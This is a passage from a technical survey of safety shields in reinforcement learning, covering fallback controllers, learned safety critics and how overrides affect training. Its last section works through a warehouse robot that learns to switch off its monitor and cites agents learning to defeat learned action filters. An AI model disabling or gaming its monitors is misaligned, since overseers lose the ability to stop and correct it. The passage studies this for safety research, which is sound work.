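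An alternative to the ellipsoid method is to simulate many random futures and check whether any fail. If the true risk of failure is above $\epsilon$, the chance that all $K$ simulated runs succeed is below $(1-\epsilon)^K$. Each check needs about 46,000 runs to get that chance down to 1% for a risk of one in 10,000. On a cart-pole task with a 20-step forecast, the ellipsoid method took 1.7 seconds, while simulating 5,000 samples took 35.6 seconds.

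One step of their proof seems to understate the risk. The check gives each of the $N$ ellipsoids its own allowance of $\epsilon_t$, but the proof then uses $\epsilon_t$ as the risk for the whole path. By the same rule of addition, a forecast of 20 steps could carry 20 times the risk, and the bound for a 200-step run would fall from 98% to 60%. Designers could fix this by dividing the allowance among the ellipsoids, which would make the rule stricter. The paper is also inconsistent about the allowance. Its text gives one in 100,000 per step, but the default setting and most of the published bounds correspond to one in 10,000.

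The measured results were much better than the bounds. On ten simulated tasks, each repeated five times, the trained system had no violations. Constrained policy optimisation, which limits only the average cost, avoided violations on two of the ten, though it had neither a fallback nor a home set. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the system had the highest return among the fully safe methods on seven tasks. Two of those seven were ties, and on another the margin (4.7 points against 4.3) was far smaller than the error bars. On the task of keeping a cart moving without dropping its pole, the system earned 31 points, while Bastani's method earned 43, the planner 65, and constrained policy optimisation 152 with some violations.

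The absence of violations was reported only for the end of training. Violations occurred early on, when the model was poorly calibrated, and the theorem does not exclude them because it assumes a calibrated model. The bell-curve assumption also failed the paper's statistical tests for most of the later steps on the obstacle tasks. Those tests used 5,000 samples, enough to detect quite small departures from a bell curve, and Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that their approximate sampling caused some of the failures.

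Goodall and Belardinelli's hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables that earns points for staying upright and for moving forward. The home set they could verify was so small that the fallback acted at every step. The robot stood still for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 points and never fell. They conclude that larger robots may need learned fallbacks that stabilise them over a wider region. *RECREG* (2026) trains the fallback at the same time as the task policy, so the set of states in which the task policy may act grows as the fallback improves.

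### Keeping a checked plan in store

All of these methods require a proof about the fallback, at least that it can keep the system inside a small home set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking a list of commands instead of a policy. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) The procedure has four steps.

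1. The task policy proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it into a sequence that begins with that command and should end somewhere safe.
3. The computer simulates the whole sequence. If the system would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever, the new sequence replaces the one in store. If not, the old sequence stays.
4. The system carries out the first command in store and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left, in which case the system keeps repeating it.

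Suppose the car is moving at 15 m/s and has stored a sequence of three seconds of braking, followed by standing still. The task policy proposes accelerating, and the fallback adds braking to the end. In the simulation, the car hits the wall, so the car discards the new sequence and starts the stored one. It does the same if the fallback malfunctions and adds more acceleration, or doesn't respond in time.

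The proof is again by induction. The store starts with a safe sequence, only another safe sequence can replace it, and carrying out the first command of a safe sequence leaves a safe remainder. Both controllers can be wrong, but the model and the program that checks sequences must be right. A second theorem states that the task policy keeps control all the time when each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the fallback always finds one, and the check recognises it. No real fallback always finds a safe continuation, so its mistakes lead to interventions, whereas in the original Simplex architecture they could have led to the loss of the plant.

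In one test, Mehmood and colleagues simulated 12 robots on the edge of a circle, each of which had to reach the opposite side. They deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting short the optimisation that computes their commands. The system rejected the new sequence ten times and used the stored one instead, and every robot reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7.

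The second test used simulated F-16 aircraft, all flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance table for unmanned aircraft, which engineers had designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept a safe separation of 5,342 feet, but Black-box Simplex let the aircraft pass at 1,600 feet and disturbed their routes much less. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet by sending the aircraft round something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

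The separations are just above the limit because the system intervenes only when it has to, and the simulated aircraft followed the model exactly. Real aircraft would need a margin. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor handling all 15 could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The check has to follow the aircraft until they have been flying apart for several seconds, which could easily take more than seven seconds of simulated flight. Failing to finish a check is harmless, but the aircraft would spend more of the flight on stored sequences.

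A stored list of commands also can't respond to events. If a gust pushes a robot off course, a fallback policy can steer it back, while a list continues as written. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for this in a version with seven robots by computing every position each robot might reach given errors in its sensors or motion. This took only about two milliseconds, but the range of possible positions widened with every step because nothing in the list corrected the errors, so robots need more empty space around them when the list is longer.

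### Handing control back

Unlike the original Simplex architecture, the one-step check automatically returns control to the reward-maximising policy. It does so as soon as a proposal from that policy passes, so the two policies can alternate rapidly.

For example, suppose the car starts 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with a task policy that always proposes accelerating. It accelerates for two steps and reaches 13 m/s with 18.5 m left. The next proposal fails the safety check, so the fallback brakes for five steps, until the car is moving at 0.5 m/s, 1.6 m from the wall. At that speed, accelerating for half a second is safe again, so the task policy regains control and the car lurches forward. The fallback stops it, the task policy accelerates it once more, and the fallback stops it with its bumper against the wall. The car has stayed within the safety rules, but the repeated switching makes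 the ride unpleasant and strains the machinery.

Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. In one version, the computer simulates the task policy for $T$ steps and returns control only if no intervention would be needed during those steps. In the other, the system must first be some distance inside the recoverable set. They used the second version for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, but the task policy regains control only when nothing is within 0.81 m. The task policy is then guaranteed at least four more steps (0.4 seconds) without an intervention. The choice of margin does not affect safety, because the one-step check runs whichever policy is in control.

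A more direct remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, which keeps a policy in control for a set number of steps after each switch. This is safe for the fallback because every state on its path is recoverable. Imposing a dwell time on the task policy would mean ignoring the check for that time, and at 15 m/s half a second is enough to leave the car unable to recover. The rover's margin guarantees the task policy a period in control without suspending the check.

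Strict conditions for returning control can also leave a system stuck. Full braking never increases the car's spare distance, which was 1.6 m when the fallback took over. If the rule required 3 m of spare distance, the car would stop 1.6 m from the wall and stay there. The rover's fallback avoids this by moving the rover again after it stops. It picks a random clear direction, turns, and drives until there is enough space for the task policy to resume.

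### Retraining the policy that failed

If the task policy regains control unchanged, it will probably make the same mistake in the same situation. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore retrains it while the fallback is in control. During this time, the task policy continues to propose actions that the system does not carry out. The computer simulates one step for each proposed action to find the resulting state and reward. An action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set receives a large penalty. The retraining can take place on a live system because the induction proof doesn't depend on any property of the task policy, before or after the update.

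They first trained the rover for five million steps in a field of 12 obstacles, with a penalty of 20,000 for any action that would require an intervention and a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target. Then they ran it from 10,000 random starting points with the fallback in place. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for a total of 70,974 steps, each producing one update to the task policy. Afterwards they tested the task policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, ending each run as soon as it would have required an intervention.

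| | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needing an intervention | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs reaching the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Runs out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

The first 20,000 updates made the policy a little safer but lowered its average return, and most of the benefit came later. Phan and colleagues also tried continuing the original training for three million more samples. This helped less than the 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on the places where the policy was failing. The obstacles were in the same positions throughout, so the table measures how well the rover learned one field.

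Their other case was an artificial pancreas, which measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin. An overdose is dangerous because it can push glucose too low, and the device can't remove insulin once it has been delivered. The fallback policy simply switches off the pump, the most cautious action available. A state counts as recoverable if glucose would never fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off from then on. High glucose would continue to rise with the pump off, so the task policy has to avoid it.

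Phan and colleagues undertrained the initial policy to imitate a device whose settings do not match the patient. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without the fallback, the initial policy reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting points, while the retrained policy never did. The average return rose from 824 to 2,402, partly because the initial policy's runs ended early.

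In both cases, the check used the same equations to make its predictions as the experiment used to simulate the rover or patient. Retraining corrects the task policy but not the check's model. If a real patient responded more strongly to insulin than the equations predict, the check could approve a dose that the fallback cannot undo. Phan and colleagues left this problem to future work, where they planned to borrow from L1Simplex, a version of the architecture that uses adaptive control to handle a system that behaves differently from its model.

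## Switching on a learned estimate of risk

Bastani's one-step check and Black-box Simplex both simulate the system before it acts, so they need equations of motion or some other model. A robot that sees its workspace only through a camera may have no such model, because nobody can write down how every pixel will change when its arm moves. But it can still record what happens after each action, and if the records include enough violations, a neural network can learn which actions tend to come before them.

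### The safety critic

A *safety critic* is a learned function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns an estimate of the risk of a later violation. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at time $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a run ends at its first violation. The risk under a policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

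The value is 1 if the present state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average value one step later, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. With a discount of 1, the value is the probability that the policy ever causes a violation. With a smaller discount, a violation $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$.

The equation also gives a way to train the critic without a model. For each recorded step, the program computes the right-hand side from the observed next state and the network's current estimates, then moves the estimate on the left towards it. The first updates raise the values of actions taken just before a violation, and later updates pass some of that value back to earlier actions.

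The agent takes the task policy's action if the critic's value for it is at most a threshold, $\epsilon_{\text{risk}}$, and otherwise the fallback acts. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) built a complete learning system around this rule. One of its navigation tasks uses a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a value of 0.33 and triggers the fallback, but one that is certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.26 and does not.

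That delay can matter even if the critic is perfectly accurate. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is doing 18 m/s, 39 m from a wall, and makes a decision every half second. It needs 32.4 m to stop, so it can still avoid the wall. If it holds its speed for one step, it will be 30 m from the wall and unable to stop in time, and it will crash by the seventh step even under full braking. The critic gives this action a value of $0.8^7$, or about 0.21, and the rule allows it. The same settings allow an action with a 37% chance of a collision at the next step, if there is no risk after that.

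A discount closer to 1 would give earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high values over so much of the state space that the critic no longer separated safe actions from unsafe ones. In their maze task they used a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15. With these settings, the critic detects a collision that is certain to happen only two steps ahead. They tuned the settings to maximise successes per violation, so the thresholds are not levels of risk that anyone had judged acceptable.

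### Recovery RL

Recovery RL trains a critic, a fallback policy that minimises the critic's value, and a task policy that maximises reward and ignores safety.

1. The designers collect examples of violations, for instance by placing the robot at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The examples don't need to show the task.
2. The program trains the critic and the fallback on these examples before the task policy does anything.
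3. The task policy then starts to learn. At each step it proposes an action, and the fallback's action replaces it if the critic's value is above the threshold.
4. After each step, the program updates the critic and the task policy with the new data. It also goes on training the fallback.

The critic learns from the actions the robot carried out, while the task policy learns from the actions it proposed, even when the fallback replaced them. When the researchers switched off this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

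They tried two kinds of fallback. One was a network that directly picked the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learned a model of the robot's motion from the same data and used it to plan a few steps ahead, adding up the critic's values over those steps.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. In four of them, a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and one of these four provided only camera images as input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more, and in one of these a second arm moved in and out of the workspace. They compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that trained a single policy with penalties or constraints. Four of the five used the same critic as Recovery RL, trained on the same examples, so those comparisons isolate the effect of a separate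 fallback.

The researchers scored each method by its number of successes divided by its number of violations, adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. On these six tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the best of the five earlier methods. The earlier methods often completed about as many tasks, but with many more violations. With the gripper, only the planning fallback did well. They suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

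This score exaggerates differences when violations are rare. A method with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and one violation cuts that to 50.5. The score is also a poor measure of absolute safety, since a method could get a high ratio by succeeding very often while still having regular violations.

The physical test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL scored about three times higher than the next best method. This result is encouraging for a real robot working from images, but each method had only three runs, and the comparison included only one of the five earlier methods and a learner with no constraints.

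More revealing is a count of which policy was in control when violations happened:

| Task | Unsafe states in the examples | Violations with the fallback already in control (direct fallback) | The same (planning fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block, moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
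| Physical robot | 649 of 6,000 | 0% | not run |

Thananjeyan and colleagues take a high percentage of violations with the fallback active as a sign that the critic works, because it detected the danger and the fallback then failed to escape. They suggest that the system could call a human supervisor instead. But this interpretation also counts a late warning as a failure of the fallback, and a discount of 0.5 makes late warnings likely. On the physical robot, every violation happened while the critic's value was below the threshold, so neither a better fallback nor a human on call would have prevented any of them.

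### Comparing an action with the fallback's own choice

A fixed threshold works badly where the fallback cannot help. Suppose the car is moving at 18 m/s, the wall is 30 m away and the fallback can only brake. Any action followed by braking ends in a crash, so with no discount every action has a risk of 1. The threshold rule gives control to the fallback and leaves it there, although the task policy might have saved the car by swerving.

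Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this by comparing the proposed action with what the fallback would do. Their method, SAILR, uses a critic $Q_{\text{fb}}(s,a)$ for the risk of taking action $a$ and following the fallback from then on. It intervenes only if

$$Q_{\text{fb}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{fb}}(s,\pi_{\text{fallback}}) > \eta,$$

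where the second term is the risk if the fallback also chooses the present action, and $\eta$ is a small margin. For the doomed car the difference is zero, so the task policy keeps control and can try the swerve.

The rule limits the risk of the whole run relative to the fallback's. The extra risk of the combined system, compared with letting the fallback act throughout, is the discounted sum of these differences along the run. An accepted action adds at most $\eta$, and an action chosen by the fallback adds nothing on average. If the critic is exact, then

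$$\text{risk of the combined system} \;\le\; \text{risk of the fallback from the start} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, a margin of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point to the risk. A margin of zero makes the combined system at least as safe as the fallback alone.

The fallback therefore only has to be safe from the states in which runs begin. For a warehouse robot that starts each run parked at its charging station, a policy of staying put would qualify. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a proven home set. Wagener and colleagues also assume that the designers know which states are unsafe, that a run can't return from them, and that they earn no reward.

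#### Learning to manage without the fallback

Some fallbacks are available only during training, for example because they need too much computation to run on the finished robot. SAILR is meant to produce a task policy that is safe without one. It trains the policy on a surrogate problem, identical to the real one except that any action the rule would reject ends the run with a reward of −1. Since ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rejected action is worse than anything else the policy can do. The training record stops at the first intervention, while the real robot continues under the fallback. The surrogate has no constraint to enforce, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

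The best policy in the surrogate never triggers an intervention if every state has at least one acceptable action. Otherwise, a policy might collect plenty of reward on its way to a state where every action is forbidden and incur the penalty only at the end. The comparison rule meets this condition because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never worse than the fallback's choice. But if the fallback can do things the task policy can't, such as press an external kill switch, the designers have to check separately that the task policy always has an acceptable action.

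For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ whose return in the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds that hold after the fallback has gone:

$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

$$\text{risk of } \hat\pi \;\le\; \text{risk of the fallback from the start} + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is any policy one might have preferred, and $P(\pi^*)$ is the chance the rule would have overruled it, with later steps discounted. At a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rule would have overruled the ideal policy in 1% of runs, SAILR loses at most two points plus $\varepsilon$.

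The second bound is weaker than it looks because it adds $\varepsilon$, an amount of reward, to a risk that can't exceed 1. If the highest possible return is 100, a policy that falls one point short of the best return already makes the bound meaningless. A more general version of the theorem divides $\varepsilon$ by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the same shortfall adds only 0.01 to the bound, but the factor in front of $P(\pi^*)$ rises from 101 to 200. This helps only if training with the larger penalty still comes as close to the best return.

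In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for circling fast along a path that lay partly outside the permitted region. The fallback policy was to brake. They also trained a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a set range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than constrained methods, and its trained policies performed about as well as those of constrained policy optimisation.

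One version for the half-cheetah replaced the critic with a rule of thumb based on the body's predicted height after one step. It had no violations during training, but its policies were consistently unsafe when the fallback was removed. The researchers think that in some states the rule left no acceptable action, so the learner couldn't avoid the penalty. The versions that looked several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the fallback.

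### Spending a budget of risk

*RECREG*, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains the fallback to minimise the probability of ever causing a violation. The fallback receives a penalty of 1 for reaching an unsafe state, with no discounting before then, so a crash a thousand steps away counts as much as one at the next step. The critic estimates the probability of a violation if the system takes the proposed action and the fallback acts from then on.

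*RECREG* mainly objects that Recovery RL's critic estimates risk for the mixture of task policy and fallback that actually runs. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and the task policy proposes accelerating for half a second. Braking could still stop the car afterwards. But if the mixture often crashes at this stage of training, the critic learns to assign accelerating a high risk, and the rule rejects an action from which the fallback could have recovered. A critic for the fallback alone would accept it. Using the mixture's risk can therefore restrict the task policy to a smaller region than necessary.

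The objection is sound, but using the mixture's risk also has an advantage. If this estimate is correct and undiscounted, the value of an accepted action already includes every risk the system will take later. The fallback's risk leaves out whatever the task policy does after the present step, so small risks can accumulate under a fixed threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give each step its own allowance $\epsilon_t$ and require the allowances to sum to at most $\epsilon$, as in their method with Gaussian processes. They also require the fallback's own risk to be below $\epsilon$ at the start of a run. They claim that, under these conditions, the probability of any violation is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy does.

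The proof seems to omit the fallback's starting risk. If the fallback acts first, it may incur a risk of nearly $\epsilon$ before the task policy has used any of the allowances, so the total could approach $2\epsilon$. Designers could correct this by reserving part of the budget for that starting risk.

Dividing the budget equally across steps is simple but strict. With a total of 0.01 and runs of 100 steps, the task policy could act only when the risk was below one in 10,000. In practice, RECREG carries the remaining budget from step to step and subtracts only the chance of a violation at the current step. Subtracting the whole future risk each time would count the same danger repeatedly.

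RECREG also handles rules about sequences of events, such as "after picking up a diver, surface within 30 steps". It adds a small automaton to the state to track how far the agent is through the sequence. In this example, the automaton is essentially a counter. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state, and the rest of the method is unchanged.

#### Three ways to estimate the risk

The *exact* mode assumes that the designers know the probability of every transition. The program computes the safest fallback and its risks in advance, so the guarantee applies from the first step of training, and the agent has to learn only the reward.

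In the *model-based* mode, the program estimates the transition probabilities by counting the outcomes of each action in each state. It then calculates or simulates the fallback's risk in that model. It accepts an action only if the estimated risk is at most $\epsilon_t - \epsilon'$, which allows for errors of up to $\epsilon'$. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence once the counts are large enough.

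The *model-free* mode learns the risk directly, as Recovery RL does, but it estimates the fallback's risk over a fixed number of steps. Its guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited learning. Both learning modes assume that if an action is too risky, the risk shows up within a known number of steps. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop in time or a submarine running out of oxygen.

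Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on small problems whose states and actions fit in a table. They measured safety over the last 100 episodes of training in each of ten repetitions. RECREG nearly always reached the required probability of safety, and it fell short mostly in problems with many states. The other methods were less consistent. These figures don't cover the early episodes, when a learned critic is most likely to be wrong.

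They also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, a method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
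| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG had the higher return on all four tasks. Each method fell just short of the required safety level once, within the reported margin of error. Both methods had access to the true transition probabilities, so the table shows that RECREG makes good use of a known risk, but not how well it estimates risk when those probabilities are unknown.

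For larger problems, RECREG uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a compressed simulator from images. RECREG simulates several futures in which the task policy acts once and the fallback then takes over, and it intervenes if too many of them contain a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Over five runs, RECREG earned more reward than the other methods, with a low rate of violations.

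They tested two rules. The first required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, keep some oxygen and avoid being hit. Obeying it also helps the score, so DreamerV3 rarely broke it even without a shield. The second, a 30-step limit on returning a diver, is the better test because a player seeking a high score has less reason to obey it. The allowance in these runs was 0.01 per step, and an episode could last up to 27,000 steps. The allowances add up to 1 after 100 steps, so the theorem provides no guarantee here and the measurements are the only evidence.

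### Learning about violations before they happen

If an action causes a violation once in 10,000 tries, a critic that always predicts zero for it has a mean squared error of 0.0001. Predicting the correct value, 0.0001, reduces that error by only 0.00000001. The training loss is therefore almost the same for both predictions, even though the difference between them could determine whether the fallback acts.

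Testing the action directly would take tens of thousands of trials, like the random simulations that Goodall and Belardinelli used ellipsoids to avoid. A shield with a model can run these trials on a computer. Without a model, the robot has to run them in the real world, and the result applies only to that action in similar states.

Recovery RL makes up for the shortage of unsafe examples by causing violations deliberately. Between 1.8% and 17% of the states in its example sets were unsafe, far more than a careful robot would meet. On the block-lifting task, performance held up when the set was cut from 20,000 recorded steps to 1,000, which would include only about 18 unsafe states at the same rate. Performance fell sharply without training on examples beforehand, but stopping updates to the critic and fallback during the task did much less harm.

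Staged violations teach the critic only about accidents the designers thought of. Driving a robot arm into the nearest obstacle shows what such collisions look like, but not what happens when a cable slips or someone moves the table. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the collisions that occurred even though its examples included collisions with the same obstacles. Designers also can't stage violations where even one is unacceptable, unless a simulator can replace the real system.

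Wagener and colleagues instead used a cost that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe set. The critic can then learn from near misses, and because the new cost is never lower than the original, it makes the rule more cautious. Defining this cost requires a way to measure the distance to the unsafe set, which is easy for a boundary on the floor but much harder for a camera image.

If the critic underestimates a risk, the robot takes the action, and a violation may then correct the estimate. Overestimates are harder to correct, because the rule blocks the action and the robot collects no evidence that it was safe. Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher risk estimate, which makes overestimates more likely. The robot may therefore keep avoiding some safe actions, so that the task policy loses reward without anyone noticing.

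SAILR's guarantee survives critic error, in the sense that the bound gets looser by a known amount. If the estimate is wrong by at most $\delta$ in every state and for every action, the limit on the combined system's risk rises by roughly

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, this is 199 times the error. An error of 0.001 could add 20 percentage points to the risk, and one of about 0.005 leaves no guarantee. The bound also depends on the largest error anywhere, while training provides the average error on the states visited. We cannot infer the largest error from that average, especially for rare violations.

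The model-based mode of RECREG also tolerates errors, but only after a lot of experience. The number of times the agent must visit each state-action pair grows as $(H/\epsilon')^2 |S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which risks must show, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error and $|S|$ is the number of states. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, that is around 100 million visits to every pair, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This is the worst case, and in experiments the agent performed well with far fewer visits. However, the requirement includes dangerous actions, which a working shield prevents the agent from taking.

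The convergence results for the two learning modes have the same difficulty in a stronger form, since they assume that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof starts the fallback's cost estimates at zero, so at first the fallback has no reason to avoid any action. It also allows the switching rule to make mistakes early on, but assumes that these eventually stop. The theorem shows that the deployed system meets its safety limit with probability one, but gives no bound on how long this takes or how many violations occur in the meantime. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees for Recovery RL to future work.

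## Training a policy that is sometimes overruled

A car travelling at 13 m/s with 18.5 m left to the wall has no room to accelerate. If its task policy proposes accelerating, the fallback brakes instead and the car stops in time. A learning algorithm usually stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If it stores "accelerate" here, the record appears to show that accelerating towards a wall slows the car down. If it stores "brake", the record matches what physically happened, but the task policy gets credit for a decision it didn't make.

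### How to record an intervention

Storing the proposed action treats the fallback as part of the car. In a car with this safety system, pressing the accelerator near a wall applies the brakes, so the stored data are consistent as long as the switching rule and the fallback stay the same. Recovery RL labels its data this way. But all forbidden proposals lead to the same braking, so training on these data does little to teach the task policy to brake by itself.

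Storing the executed action works with *off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), because they can learn from actions that the policy being trained did not choose. *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the policy they are improving chose every recorded action, and storing an action that overruled the policy violates this assumption.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to compare these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. (Run-time assurance is engineers' term for a monitor that corrects unsafe commands.) In one task, agents had to keep a pendulum upright, and the highest possible return was 1,000. When the record contained executed actions, SAC earned 985, and it earned the same when the researchers switched the fallback off. PPO earned only 851, which dropped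 to 307 with the fallback off because the pendulum usually fell within about 65 of the 200 steps. When the record contained proposed actions, PPO earned 988 with the fallback on or off.

Designers can also keep the proposed action in the training data and subtract a penalty for each intervention, which trains the task policy to avoid interventions. SAILR's surrogate problem goes further and ends the run at the first intervention. Neural Simplex retraining adds a simulated outcome for the rejected action, but this requires a model of the environment. The remaining option is to leave the fallback's steps out of the policy update.

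### Ignoring an override or planning around it

The choice of label also affects whether a learner tries to avoid interventions. Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box. The long route earns 6 points, and a short cut along the edge of the dock earns 10. A monitor on the short cut stops the robot nine times out of ten, and a stopped robot earns nothing. The robot can also switch the monitor off first, for a penalty of 1 point.

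| Plan | Return if nothing overrides the robot | Average return with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 6 | 6 |
| Short cut | 10 | 1 |
| Switch off the monitor, then short cut | 9 | 9 |

Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, values an action at its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

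If Q-learning stores executed actions, it records "stop" when the monitor intervenes, and the estimate for driving on doesn't change. That estimate comes entirely from the one attempt in ten that the monitor lets through, so it is 10. Q-learning therefore chooses the short cut as if the monitor did not exist, and earns 1 point on average.

Evolution strategies instead learn to switch off the monitor. They try out whole policies and compare their total returns, and switching it off earns 9 points, more than either alternative.

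Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this difference is general. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary Markov decision process with one added function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later clarified that the agent chooses from the state alone, without observing the modification. The Q-learning equation does not contain $P_A$, so overrides cannot change its solution. The total return does depend on $P_A$, so an agent that maximises it can learn to prefer states with fewer overrides, or actions that get past the check. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. A safety critic is also a learned filter, so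 a task policy could learn to exploit its errors.

Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the best next action in the equation with a sampled one. If Sarsa uses the next action the robot executed, the short cut is worth $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, and the robot learns to switch off the monitor. If it samples the next action from the policy instead, the short cut is worth 10, and the robot learns to ignore the monitor. The two versions of Sarsa behave differently even though both are on-policy, whereas earlier experimenters had suspected that on-policy learners respond to overrides and off-policy learners don't.

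Q-learning also stops being indifferent to interventions if it stores proposed actions. Every stopped attempt then counts as driving on for no reward, so the estimated value of driving on falls to 1 and switching off the monitor becomes the best plan. Recovery RL stores proposed actions, so training favours avoiding the fallback wherever interventions reduce the task policy's reward. This helps if the policy avoids interventions by driving more carefully.

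#### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong called agents with this indifference to interruption *safely interruptible*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that interruptions during training make no difference to the expected value of the policy such an agent eventually learns. Orseau and Armstrong were worried about a robot with a red stop button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), explains that an agent that loses reward whenever someone presses the button may learn to disable it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change.

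Indifference to the monitor doesn't make the robot safe. The Q-learning robot keeps heading for the edge of the dock, and if someone removes the monitor it will drive along the edge every time. That behaviour is fine if the interruptions had a temporary cause, such as building work on the dock. If the edge is dangerous and the reward doesn't reflect that, the fallback has to stay. Langlois and Everitt add that a learner of this kind also ignores changes it ought to avoid, such as damage to its own motors.

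Their result also needs data about the forbidden action. If the monitor stopped every attempt, the robot would never find out what driving on earns, and its estimate would be a guess by the neural network. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid using such guesses in value updates. Their system replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, stores the executed action, and takes the maximum only over the permitted set $A_{\text{safe}}$:

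$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a')\right].$$

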